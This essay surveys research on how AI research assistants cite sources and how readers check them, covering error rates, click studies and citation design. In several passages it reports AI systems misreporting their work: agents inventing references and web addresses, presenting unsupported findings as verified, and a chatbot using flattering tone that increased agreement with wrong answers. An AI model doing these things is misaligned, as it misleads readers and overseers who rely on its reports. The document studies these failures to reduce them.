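# How AI Research Assistants Should Make Their Claims Easy to Verify

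## What a reader needs in order to check a claim

An AI research assistant takes a question, searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer or a report with citations. The industry calls the long-running kind, which may open dozens of pages before writing, a "deep research agent". The reader usually hasn't seen the sources. To check a sentence, the reader has to open the page behind it, find the right passage, compare it with the sentence, and then decide whether to trust the page.

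Checking AI output already takes a noticeable part of scientists' time. For *AI in Science*, a study led from Google, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in research is moving downstream, to experiments and validation. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of the 637 respondents had a larger backlog than before, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage. Codreanu told Hall that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter, which for someone who saves seven hours is more than an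 hour and three-quarters a week. The respondents estimated these figures themselves, and they came from online panels, where heavy AI users may be overrepresented. Better-written answers could reduce the time spent checking, but they would not speed up the laboratory work that makes up much of the bottleneck.

### How a research assistant works, and where errors enter

The assistant first turns the question into search queries. It can search too broadly or for the wrong thing, and it can stop before it has found what the question needs. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists both as failures, along with choosing sources in a biased way and neglecting contradictions between them. The last two can happen when the assistant decides which results to open and use. They are hard for a reader to spot because the answer doesn't mention pages the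 assistant never opened.

Next the assistant picks out passages or condenses them into notes. A passage can lose the context it needs to be understood, and a note that merges several pages can confuse which fact came from which page. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such faults occur in three open-source systems that divide the work among several language models. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the word-for-word excerpts had a fault. The rate was 62.0% for sentences that summarised several pages and 70.8% for notes that another model wrote from this material. In one note in their data, a model wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but the press release it cited contains only the $1 billion figure.

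The model that then writes the report often works from notes and never reads the source pages, which Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone. The report can lose a citation that was in the notes. In one case, a note quoted and linked to the 1992 shareholder letter of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, but the final report paraphrased the note without a link. The report can also use a number in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers that AI research agents had written and found 53 unsupported numbers in its samples, 47 of which were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic.

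Most harmful errors seem to occur late in a run, when the agent settles on an answer or writes it up. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts mark the harmful errors in the logs of 2,790 runs, after language models had proposed candidates. Only 2.9% of the search steps contained one, compared with 60.5% of the steps where the agent settled on an answer and 51.8% of those where it wrote the answer up. The figure for searching is low partly because the annotators did not count a failed search as an error, and the models in those runs are now more than a year old. Still, Hirsch and colleagues, using a different method, traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the model that assembles the report. About 31% of the final-report errors were statements without support in the material, and the rest were citation mistakes. Their study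 covered 20 questions, and their automated judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of sentences.

A reader who follows a link to a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models and found that they consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but did worst at making their sentences match the facts on those pages.

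### Claims, sources and support

A claim is a statement in the output that could be true or false. One sentence may hold several, as the PwC sentence does. A source is the document or data from which a claim is supposed to come, and a citation links the claim to its source. A citation can be coarse, such as a link to a long PDF, or fine, such as a link to one passage. This difference matters because *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines a sentence as verifiable only if users can determine *with ease* that the cited quotations support it.

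*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of support. A set of passages *P* supports a sentence *s*, read as of a time *t*, if an ordinary listener would agree, at the level of confidence the evaluators have chosen, with the statement "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

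Before applying the test, one has to rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until a reader knows who "he" is and when he was that age. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the full version is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source, an encyclopedia paragraph, gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his age. The claim still passes because the reader can do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can be hard to judge. A source with the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) supports "the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes" only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all the figures refer to the cinema versions. They told annotators to fail a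 sentence if its wording was misleading, if it left out important context or if it changed even a small detail.

The test deliberately does not check whether the source is right. If the encyclopedia had misprinted the album's date as November 1986, the claim that Harrison was 43 when the album came out would pass the test even though it is false.

Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) refers to a study of AI in research by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An editor's note at the top of the article now reports that, after an internal review, MIT declared it had no confidence in the study's data or in the truth of its findings. An assistant that had summarised the study faithfully would have made claims that matched the source but that nobody should rely on. Those claims could still be true, but the study gives no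 good reason to believe them.

A claim can also be true but unsupported, as in one of the logs that Wang and colleagues studied. The system was asked for the title of an essay, and one clue was that its author had later given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad within two years. One part of the system reported a historian with seven such talks, but the log contains no search to support the report, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent repeated the finding as verified, and the title it gave was correct. Errors were common even in runs that ended in a right answer, with 36.9% of them containing at least one harmful error.

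To verify a claim, a reader has to check whether the source supports it and then whether it is true. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, follows the same order in its evaluation method. When a claim matters to the verdict, the checker looks at the cited pages first and searches more widely only if necessary. A reader in a hurry will usually check only whether the source supports the claim, which is reasonable when the source has a good record but risky when the only source is an unreviewed preprint.

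### An example: the four-day week

Someone has asked a research assistant whether a four-day working week raises output. The answer below and the two trials in it are invented.

1. In the Northgate trial, at a software company, "output per employee rose by 6% over six months".
2. In the Calder trial, at a call centre, output rose by 5%.
3. A four-day week therefore raises output in office work.
4. Ford gave its factory workers a five-day week in 1926.
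5. No trial has tested this in hospitals.

The answer cites page 12 of the Northgate report for the quotation, and a reader can search that page for the words. The 5% figure does not appear in the Calder report, which the answer also cites. The assistant calculated it from a table in that report, which lists 1,200 calls a week before the change and 1,260 after it. A reader who knows those two numbers can redo the calculation in seconds. Without them, the reader may search the report for "5%", fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that the assistant made it up.

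The conclusion about office work cites both reports but fails the support test. The reports describe a rise in output at one software company and one call centre, not in office work generally. Like the 5%, the conclusion is an *inferred claim*, meaning that the assistant derived it from the sources but no source states it. The 5% follows from the table by arithmetic, but the conclusion also depends on the assumption that other offices resemble these two workplaces. The reader can't weigh that assumption unless the assistant states it.

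The sentence about Ford is true but has no citation. It is a *recalled claim*, meaning that the model produced it from its training and not from a page it opened for the task. The reader has to find a source alone, though this is quick for such a well-known fact. The sentence about hospitals is harder to check because no page about a single trial could support it. A published review of all the trials would help or, failing that, a record of where the assistant looked.

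### When a check pays

Nobody verifies every sentence of a long report, and nobody should. A check is worth making when

*chance of error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > checking cost*

where checking cost is the time and effort that the check takes, and both costs are in the same unit. Say that a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, that the check always reveals an error, and that a reader who acts on the wrong claim loses 60 minutes. The check then saves 0.10 × 1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average. If it takes 3 minutes it pays, and if it takes 8 it doesn't. The difference between 3 and 8 minutes can easily be the difference between a link to a passage and a link to a forty-page PDF.

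The rule is crude. Readers seldom know how likely a given sentence is to be wrong, and evenly confident prose doesn't help them guess. The harm from an error may fall on someone else, such as a patient, so a reader who considers only their own time will check too little. It is also easy to forget the chance that a check will expose an error. Opening the cited page will expose a misquotation almost every time, but comparing a faithful summary with the Toner-Rodgers preprint would not have revealed the problems in the preprint itself.

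By the same rule, if a better model lowers the chance of error from 10% to 2%, the check is worth only 1.2 minutes of the reader's time, so even the 3-minute version is no longer worth doing. Readers will then sensibly skip it and miss the remaining errors, unless checking gets faster about as quickly as the models improve. Reducing the time it takes to check a claim therefore seems worthwhile even to someone who expects models to keep improving.

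People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, at least roughly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They measured overreliance, meaning how often participants accepted wrong AI output. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations from the AI did not reduce overreliance, and the same was true in easy mazes. In hard mazes, where working alone took more effort, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI explained its answer than when it gave only the answer. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as evidence that overreliance is largely a choice about effort rather than a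 fixed flaw in human thinking. The results may not apply to real cited answers, since a maze has one clear right answer and a research question often has none.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, so an account of how the model reasoned is not enough. They compare a highlighted path through a maze to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to confirm even if it was slow to find. Of the 29 experimental tasks in their table of earlier work, five had explanations that allowed verification. Those five are the only tasks where they credit the explanation with making a person and an AI perform better together than either did alone. They sorted studies whose results were already known, so this pattern is suggestive but doesn't test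 their claim. The claim still fits cited answers well, because a citation to a short passage works as a certificate in a way that a description of the assistant's search strategy mostly doesn't.

Some answers have no short proof that a reader can check. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted path that runs into a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, one hospital trial would refute the claim "No trial has tested this in hospitals", but a failed search would not prove it. Suppose again that the claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and that an error would waste 60 minutes of the reader's time. Suppose also that half an hour of searching would turn up an existing trial half the time. The search would save 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average but take 30, so it isn't worthwhile for a casual reader. A hospital manager who is about to fund what looks like the first such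 trial might waste 100 hours of work if the claim is wrong, so the same search would save the manager 300 minutes on average.

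## How people check AI answers in practice

In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said that they check its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other pages online. That group could include both people who open every source and people who looked up one odd claim months ago, so the figure is a poor guide to how many errors people would catch.

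### Clicks that people report and clicks that researchers record

Surveys that ask whether people click links get closer to actual behaviour. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Among those who had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week, 33% said they always or often click its links, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports on a UK survey by another polling company, Ipsos. In that survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview, the summary Google puts above many of its results. Ipsos ran the survey for the AOP, a trade body whose members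 lose visitors when readers don't click. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, but only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all. Among those who do, Press Gazette gives the figure as 42%, including 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports the 4% under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources", which is easy to misread as a finding about chatbot users.

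Browsing records show that people rarely click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the logs of 900 US adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 unique Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also stopped browsing more often after seeing a page with a summary (26% of visits) than one without (16%). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same data, allowing for the type of query and each person's habits, and still found that people clicked fewer results and stopped browsing more often when a summary appeared. They don't claim that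 the summaries caused this, because people weren't randomly assigned to see them.

The Reuters Institute describes its self-reports as broadly in line with tracking data of this kind, which seems to overstate the agreement. If the third of users who say they click "often" saw as many summaries as everyone else and clicked a link in only one in ten, they would click on 3.3% of all visits. That is more than three times the share Pew recorded, without counting any clicks from the "sometimes" group. The two samples differ, and Pew's method misses some clicks because it covers only the first three links in each summary and only the next page the person opened. Even so, people probably overstate or misremember how often they click.

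Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. Someone can check a summary without clicking its links by comparing it with an ordinary search result. People also click for other reasons. According to The Decoder, 51% of the chatbot users who click through want more detail, 44% want to verify facts and 43% want to check the source. In the six-country survey, people who trusted AI answers were more likely to say that they always or often click (46%) than people who distrusted them (20%), which would be surprising if people clicked mainly to test answers. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to read further, but says that clicking may also build trust when the page matches the answer. For many searches, a check isn't worthwhile anyway because an error would matter very little to the reader.

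Even people asked to judge an AI answer's accuracy may not check its references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, then study each answer and evaluate its accuracy. The students got no instructions about the references. On every system, they hovered over references less than 25% of the time and clicked on them even less often. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references Ouyang and Narechania had rated as poor. The sample was tiny, the systems date from mid-2025, and mouse movements are only a rough guide to what someone reads. The students may also have known some of the answers already.

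A citation can influence people who never open it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026) describes interviews in which Nick Hagar of Northwestern University and colleagues asked 20 people about using AI for news. Participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking, and some described trust as "a transitive property" that passes from the outlet to the AI. Similarly, Reeves reports that about a third of users in the Ipsos survey feel no need to click if they completely trust the source. However, a respected outlet's name doesn't show that the cited page supports the AI's claim.

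### When half the answers are wrong

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) controlled which chatbot answers were wrong, so their experiment, unlike browsing logs, can show whether people check the answers that most need it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and working links to sources already on the screen. Each participant was meant to see three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search for the question, or use any other site, including other chatbots. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

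People mostly checked everything or nothing. Eighty-two opened at least one non-AI page for each of the six questions, 63 opened none for any question, and 54 fell in between. Yet 115 wrote that they check in some circumstances, such as when an answer sounds wrong. In the logs, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside pages, and people were more likely to open them when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was actually wrong made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, designers can't count on readers to notice and check the wrong claims.

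The chatbot's own links made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened, even though 82 people looked outside the chatbot for every question. Yazan and colleagues don't establish why. The search button may have been easier to use, or people may have wanted evidence that the chatbot hadn't selected, in which case better citations alone won't satisfy them.

The number of non-AI pages that someone opened did not predict whether they answered correctly, either when the chatbot was right or when it was wrong. The choice of questions is probably part of the reason. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions on which sources conflict, and they took the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results. One question was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The correct answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela,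 but anyone who checked Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries would have found Venezuela ranked ahead of Colombia.

Another possible reason is *anchoring*, the tendency to judge new information by how well it fits the first thing one heard. Everyone in the experiment saw the chatbot's answer first. When participants explained their decisions, the most common theme was agreement between sources, and Yazan and colleagues think that people often stopped searching once they found one page that agreed with the chatbot. Someone who has read "Venezuela" and stops at the first page that confirms it may never reach the page that gives the answer as Colombia. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no group searched before seeing the chatbot's answer, and the extension logged which pages people opened but not what they read.

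Participants who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, gave more correct answers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could therefore be a useful strategy, but the evidence is thin. Participants chose their own tools, so those who used several AI tools may have differed from the rest in patience or search skill. Yazan and colleagues therefore separated differences between people from differences within one person's answers. People who generally used other AI tools more were more accurate. If the tools were responsible, the same person should also have been more accurate on questions where they used them more than usual. The analysis found no such improvement, though people's habits were so stable that there may have been too little variation to detect one. On the questions where the first chatbot was wrong, when a second opinion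 should matter most, the link between using other AI tools and accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The experiment randomized the chatbot's tone, so it can support a causal claim about tone. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis, and gave reworded versions of the neutral answers. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often, but tone had no detectable effect on whether they checked. The statistical evidence for the effect on agreement is not very strong (p = 0.03), and the paper ran many tests, so a replication would be useful.

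People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Researchers call rejecting right answers underreliance, and a warning that makes readers suspicious of everything would encourage it.

People probably check less in ordinary life than they did in this experiment, where a search button sat below every answer and participants knew that the extension was logging the pages they visited. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

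### Academics on their own tasks

Quiz questions have one right answer, and little depends on getting it right. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) instead watched 16 academics do research tasks they had already planned to do with an AI tool. Eleven were doctoral students and five were postdoctoral researchers, from fields including law, finance and psychology. Each worked for half an hour on a video call, thinking aloud, and then gave an interview. Visani Scozzi and colleagues did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

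People usually checked an answer when something seemed wrong: a claim didn't fit what they already knew, a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, or a bold statement had no reference. One participant noticed that the tool had merged two items from a list in the paper. Two became suspicious because a long answer cited at most five sources in its text but listed many more at the end, 33 in one case. Noticing most of these problems requires knowing the topic or the source. Some participants said they check unfamiliar material especially carefully, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed that researchers new to a topic often did not check at all, and one admitted accepting claims that sounded plausible.

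Participants also let known errors pass. One noticed that ChatGPT had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used GPT-4V, a different version of the model, but decided that the difference didn't matter for their purpose. The same participant did want to find out what "prior research" referred to in ChatGPT's answer, because it concerned the origin of a dataset central to the task. The participant seems to have sensibly weighed the effort of following up each problem against how much it mattered.

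Six of the 16 put off checking until they needed to use the information, for example in a thesis or a review protocol. This saves effort because much of what an assistant finds is never used. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the postponed check may never happen. They also cite earlier research that found that information people first accept as true keeps influencing their reasoning. A claim someone plans to check in March may already have determined which papers they read in January and February.

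One successful check could be enough for someone to stop checking. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT in the past looked up the second quotation in a new session. Its two parts were in the paper, but in separate sentences of the same paragraph, which the tool had apparently joined into one quotation. The participant judged it correct and accepted the other three quotations without looking them up. Even an exact match would have been weak evidence about those three. If a tool gets one quotation in five wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three unchecked quotations is wrong is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

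Some answers seemed relevant only because they repeated the request, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues call an *illusion of relevance*. One participant wanted papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The first answer opened with a paragraph that mentioned storytelling, but the papers below it were not really about storytelling. The participant noticed this only at the second answer, wondered whether the word "narratives" in the original prompt was to blame, and had to reread the conversation to find out what had gone wrong. When a person restates a question, the listener can correct any misunderstanding and expect the answer to match the restatement. The AI tools restated the question and then listed sources on something else, often with titles so close to the topic that participants had to open the papers to discover the mismatch. One participant had learned to skip the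 first paragraph of every answer.

Even with the right paper open, participants didn't always find the claim. The quickest way to find a claim in a long document is to search for its words, but this fails if the assistant has changed them. One participant copied "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT into the paper's search box and found nothing, but a search for "mind perception" worked. Others never found their passage, because the tool had reworded it or because they had forgotten the tool's exact wording by the time they had the paper open. Tools only occasionally indicated where in the source a claim was, as when one gave the page number of a quotation from an uploaded PDF.

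A wrong description can also lead someone to reject a paper without checking it. The participant who was looking for storytelling papers discarded one because Consensus, a search tool for research papers, had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Such errors are hard to notice afterwards because people rarely go back to a paper they have ruled out.

A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of these habits are. People thinking aloud are also more likely to mention deliberate decisions than quick ones, so most decisions to skip a check probably don't appear in the recordings.

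Researchers are not much stricter in their own writing. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers through social media and email and received 94 valid responses. Of these respondents, 41.5% said they paste BibTeX entries (ready-made reference records) into their papers without checking them. Thirteen of the 75 who use AI tools said they cite papers an AI has suggested without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 do not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Those 24 may have had little reason to, since Xu and colleagues found invalid references in only about 1% of the published papers they examined. Actual habits may be worse than the survey suggests, because respondents tend to overstate their diligence.

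When Xu and colleagues asked who is mainly responsible for correct references, 91.5% of respondents named the authors. If authors paste references without checking them and reviewers leave the checking to authors, quite possibly nobody has checked a given reference in a published paper. An assistant that takes a claim and its citation from such a paper should open the cited work.

### What an assistant has to do for such readers

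Few readers open a source, so the evidence has to be where they are already reading. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked, so a preview with the supporting passage would probably reach more people than a link to the top of a page, though it would still reach only a minority. The assistant therefore has to compare each sentence with its source before the reader sees it, and treat the reader's check as a second safeguard that will usually be missing.

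The assistant also can't rely on readers to work out which claims are doubtful, because their checking had little to do with whether the chatbot was wrong. Where sources conflict, the assistant should say so. A good answer to the biodiversity question would name Colombia, mention that a well-known Wikipedia list puts Venezuela second, and explain why the assistant prefers the other figures. A reader who later finds the Wikipedia page will then already know about the disagreement. Without that warning, the page could lead readers to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

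To help readers who open a source, the assistant should keep the source's own terms wherever readers are likely to search for them, and say where in the document to look. It should describe each source by what it contains. If a search for storytelling papers found only papers on interviews, the assistant should say so in the first sentence of its answer instead of paraphrasing the request. A plain tone has no downside and may keep some readers from agreeing with a claim without good reason.

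Citations should remain useful when people check a claim later. Someone might copy "output rose by 5%" from the four-day-week answer into a slide and come back to it three months later, when the conversation is gone and the web page has changed. The assistant should make it easy to copy the sentence together with its reference, the two call totals behind the percentage and the date it read the page.

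Some readers check one item and then trust the rest, and the assistant can't choose which item they check. If its quotations are exact but its summaries are loose, a reader who checks only a quotation will trust the summaries too much. The assistant needs to hold every kind of claim to the same standard or tell the reader which kind is less reliable.

Some people will ignore the assistant's links whatever it does. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, nearly all of the participants who searched did so. The assistant can still help these people by suggesting a search that doesn't contain its answer. If it wrongly says that Venezuela is second in plant biodiversity, a reader who searches for "number of plant species by South American country" has a fair chance of finding the error. Searching for "Venezuela second in plant biodiversity" will mostly turn up pages that agree with the assistant.

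## Giving each claim a source the reader can open

To make a claim checkable, the assistant has to link it to a page that exists, contains the evidence and is accessible to the reader. How this can fail depends partly on when the assistant adds the citation.

### Where citations come from

Some assistants write each citation together with its sentence. A language model generates citations the same way it generates other text, so when it has to write out a web address or a full reference, it can produce a plausible one that doesn't exist. Developers can prevent this by numbering the retrieved passages, letting the model write only the numbers, and having ordinary software replace each number with the stored address. The model can still choose the wrong number or leave it out, and in systems that pass notes between models, the number can get lost. Hirsch and colleagues treat a statement based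 on an uncited note as a different type of error from a statement whose citation the model itself dropped. The distinction affects how the error can be fixed, because a model that receives a note without its source can't restore the link unless it searches again.

Other assistants write the sentence first and then look for a source, which produces a *post-hoc citation*. The typical error is citing a real source that is the wrong one. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid the citation in 299 passages from computer science papers and had models look for the cited paper with a scholarly search engine. The best model found it 72% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 64%. Not every miss is an error, because another paper may support the claim equally well. But the test was also easier because it included only passages whose cited paper a simple search could find. Some post-hoc methods don't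 search and instead use the model's internal signals to trace a finished sentence back to its source, which takes extra computation (*C²-Cite*, 2026).

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares writing citations along with the text to adding them afterwards (post-hoc). It tested both on four datasets and recommends post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses. Human evaluators found every claim properly backed in 78% of the outputs with post-hoc citations and 69% of the others. On a fact-checking dataset, however, citations written along with the text scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%). Nearly all the tests used one small model, so the comparison may not apply to current assistants.

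Post-hoc search also has a weakness that these scores don't measure. The assistant already has its answer and looks for a page that agrees, like a reader who searches for "Venezuela second in plant biodiversity". It seems safer to cite numbered passages while writing, then compare every sentence with its passage in a second pass. If a sentence lacks support, the assistant should be able to change or delete it instead of only searching for a page that fits.

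### Invented references

Besides surveying researchers, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science. Their software searched for each title in a computer science bibliography and Google Scholar, then on the open web. If nothing matched, a language model reread the reference in case the software had misread it, and the search ran again. They counted a reference as invalid if no title in the results was more than 90% similar, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. Of 331,809 references, 50.3% were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's. The team checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid. Because the software compared only titles, a reference with a real title but the wrong authors counted as valid.

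These rates are a poor guide to what a research assistant does when it reads pages, because the prompts required a fixed number of references on a broad field, with no claim to support, and the models are all more than a year old. But turning on web search made no consistent difference, so search access isn't enough if the model still writes references from memory. With search on, the models correctly classified an average of only 38% of a set of 50 valid and 50 invalid references, which is worse than guessing. Developers should therefore look references up in a database rather than ask the model whether they are real.

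AI research assistants also cite web addresses that don't open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten models and agents had cited. When an address didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. Between 5% and 18% of addresses failed to open, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Some of those were probably real pages that the archive had never saved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either system.

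They also gave three models, including GPT-5.1, a link checker to correct their own citations. They report that the share of addresses that didn't open fell below 1% for all three, although their table still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had flagged.

Invented references have also entered the literature that assistants read. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 2.5 million papers for references that matched no known work, then subtracted the rate from before chatbots became common. They estimate that four large collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. When they traced biology preprints to their journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained. *Detecting Hallucinated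 and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. An assistant that copies a reference from a bibliography can therefore pass on an invented one.

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on companies' use of AI agents that contained many faulty references. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators disputed the report's claims about them (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). GPTZero checked the references and reported the results in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero sells a tool that detects invented references, so it has an interest in finding them, but it published its verdict on each of the 45 citations. Five accurately identified a real source,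 28 had an altered title or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that KPMG used an AI tool, though AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

GPTZero also judged whether the sources it could trace supported KPMG's claims. It judged that only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. The reference for UBS, for instance, led to a real magazine article, but GPTZero found no description of AI agents in it. UBS called KPMG's account "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. Software that only checks whether references exist would have passed the UBS citation and flagged several altered references whose sources supported KPMG's claims.

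### Seven steps from claim to citation

The first claim in the four-day-week answer was that in the Northgate trial "output per employee rose by 6% over six months". The trial and the details added to it here are invented.

The assistant should open the Northgate report before citing it, and in general should cite only pages it has opened for the task. This requires loading a page for each source and rules out sources that the model can recall but can't open. An assistant that skips this step will eventually give a web address that never existed or a title that no search can find.

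If the assistant met the 6% in a news story, it should go to the report itself, because each retelling can lose a detail, such as the six months. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the originals. Some cited syndicated or copied versions, even though a Google search returned the original among its first three results. Originals can be long, technical or hard to find, so a link to a good summary may help as well. If someone has shown that the original is wrong, the assistant needs to cite that work too. For example, anyone who cites KPMG's report now should also cite GPTZero's investigation.

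The citation belongs directly after the quotation, not at the end of the paragraph. If a paragraph makes four claims, each with its own source, and lists all four sources at the end, a reader checking one claim opens 2.5 pages on average to find the right one, and has to open all four to learn that a claim has no support. In KPMG's report, one footnote seems to have appeared two paragraphs too late. Precise placement makes sentences more cluttered, and the writer may have to split some of them. Newer models mostly place citations precisely. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini put a citation right at the claim for 47.7% of clinical claims and within the widest distance tested for 86.3%, while GPT-5.4 put one right at the claim for 99.8%.

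The assistant should also give the author, the date and the kind of source. These details take only a few words, and the many readers who never click the link will still see them. Here they would show that Northgate wrote the report on its own trial, which a reader may want to take into account. They also help a reader find the document if the link breaks. One of KPMG's references gave only a Czech bank's name, the title "George Internet Banking" and the year, and GPTZero couldn't tell which page KPMG was citing. The assistant should copy these details from the page. According to *MuninAI* (2026), a study of model-written reference records found the most errors in the DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to a paper.

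The assistant should also say where in the document the evidence is, such as page 12. To do so, it has to store the location with every note it takes. Page numbers can differ between a PDF and its printed version, so it helps to add a section heading or a few words quoted from the passage. Without a location, the reader has to search the whole file and may miss the passage.

If a page could change, the assistant should keep a dated copy. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center estimate that a quarter of the webpages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. KPMG's withdrawal also broke links. A dead link is obvious, but after a silent edit the link still opens, and the reader may think the assistant made the claim up. Copies take storage, and some publishers block them. The assistant should keep the live link beside the copy, because corrections appear only on the live page. For example,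 a copy of the Quanta article from before MIT disowned the Toner-Rodgers study would lack the editor's note.

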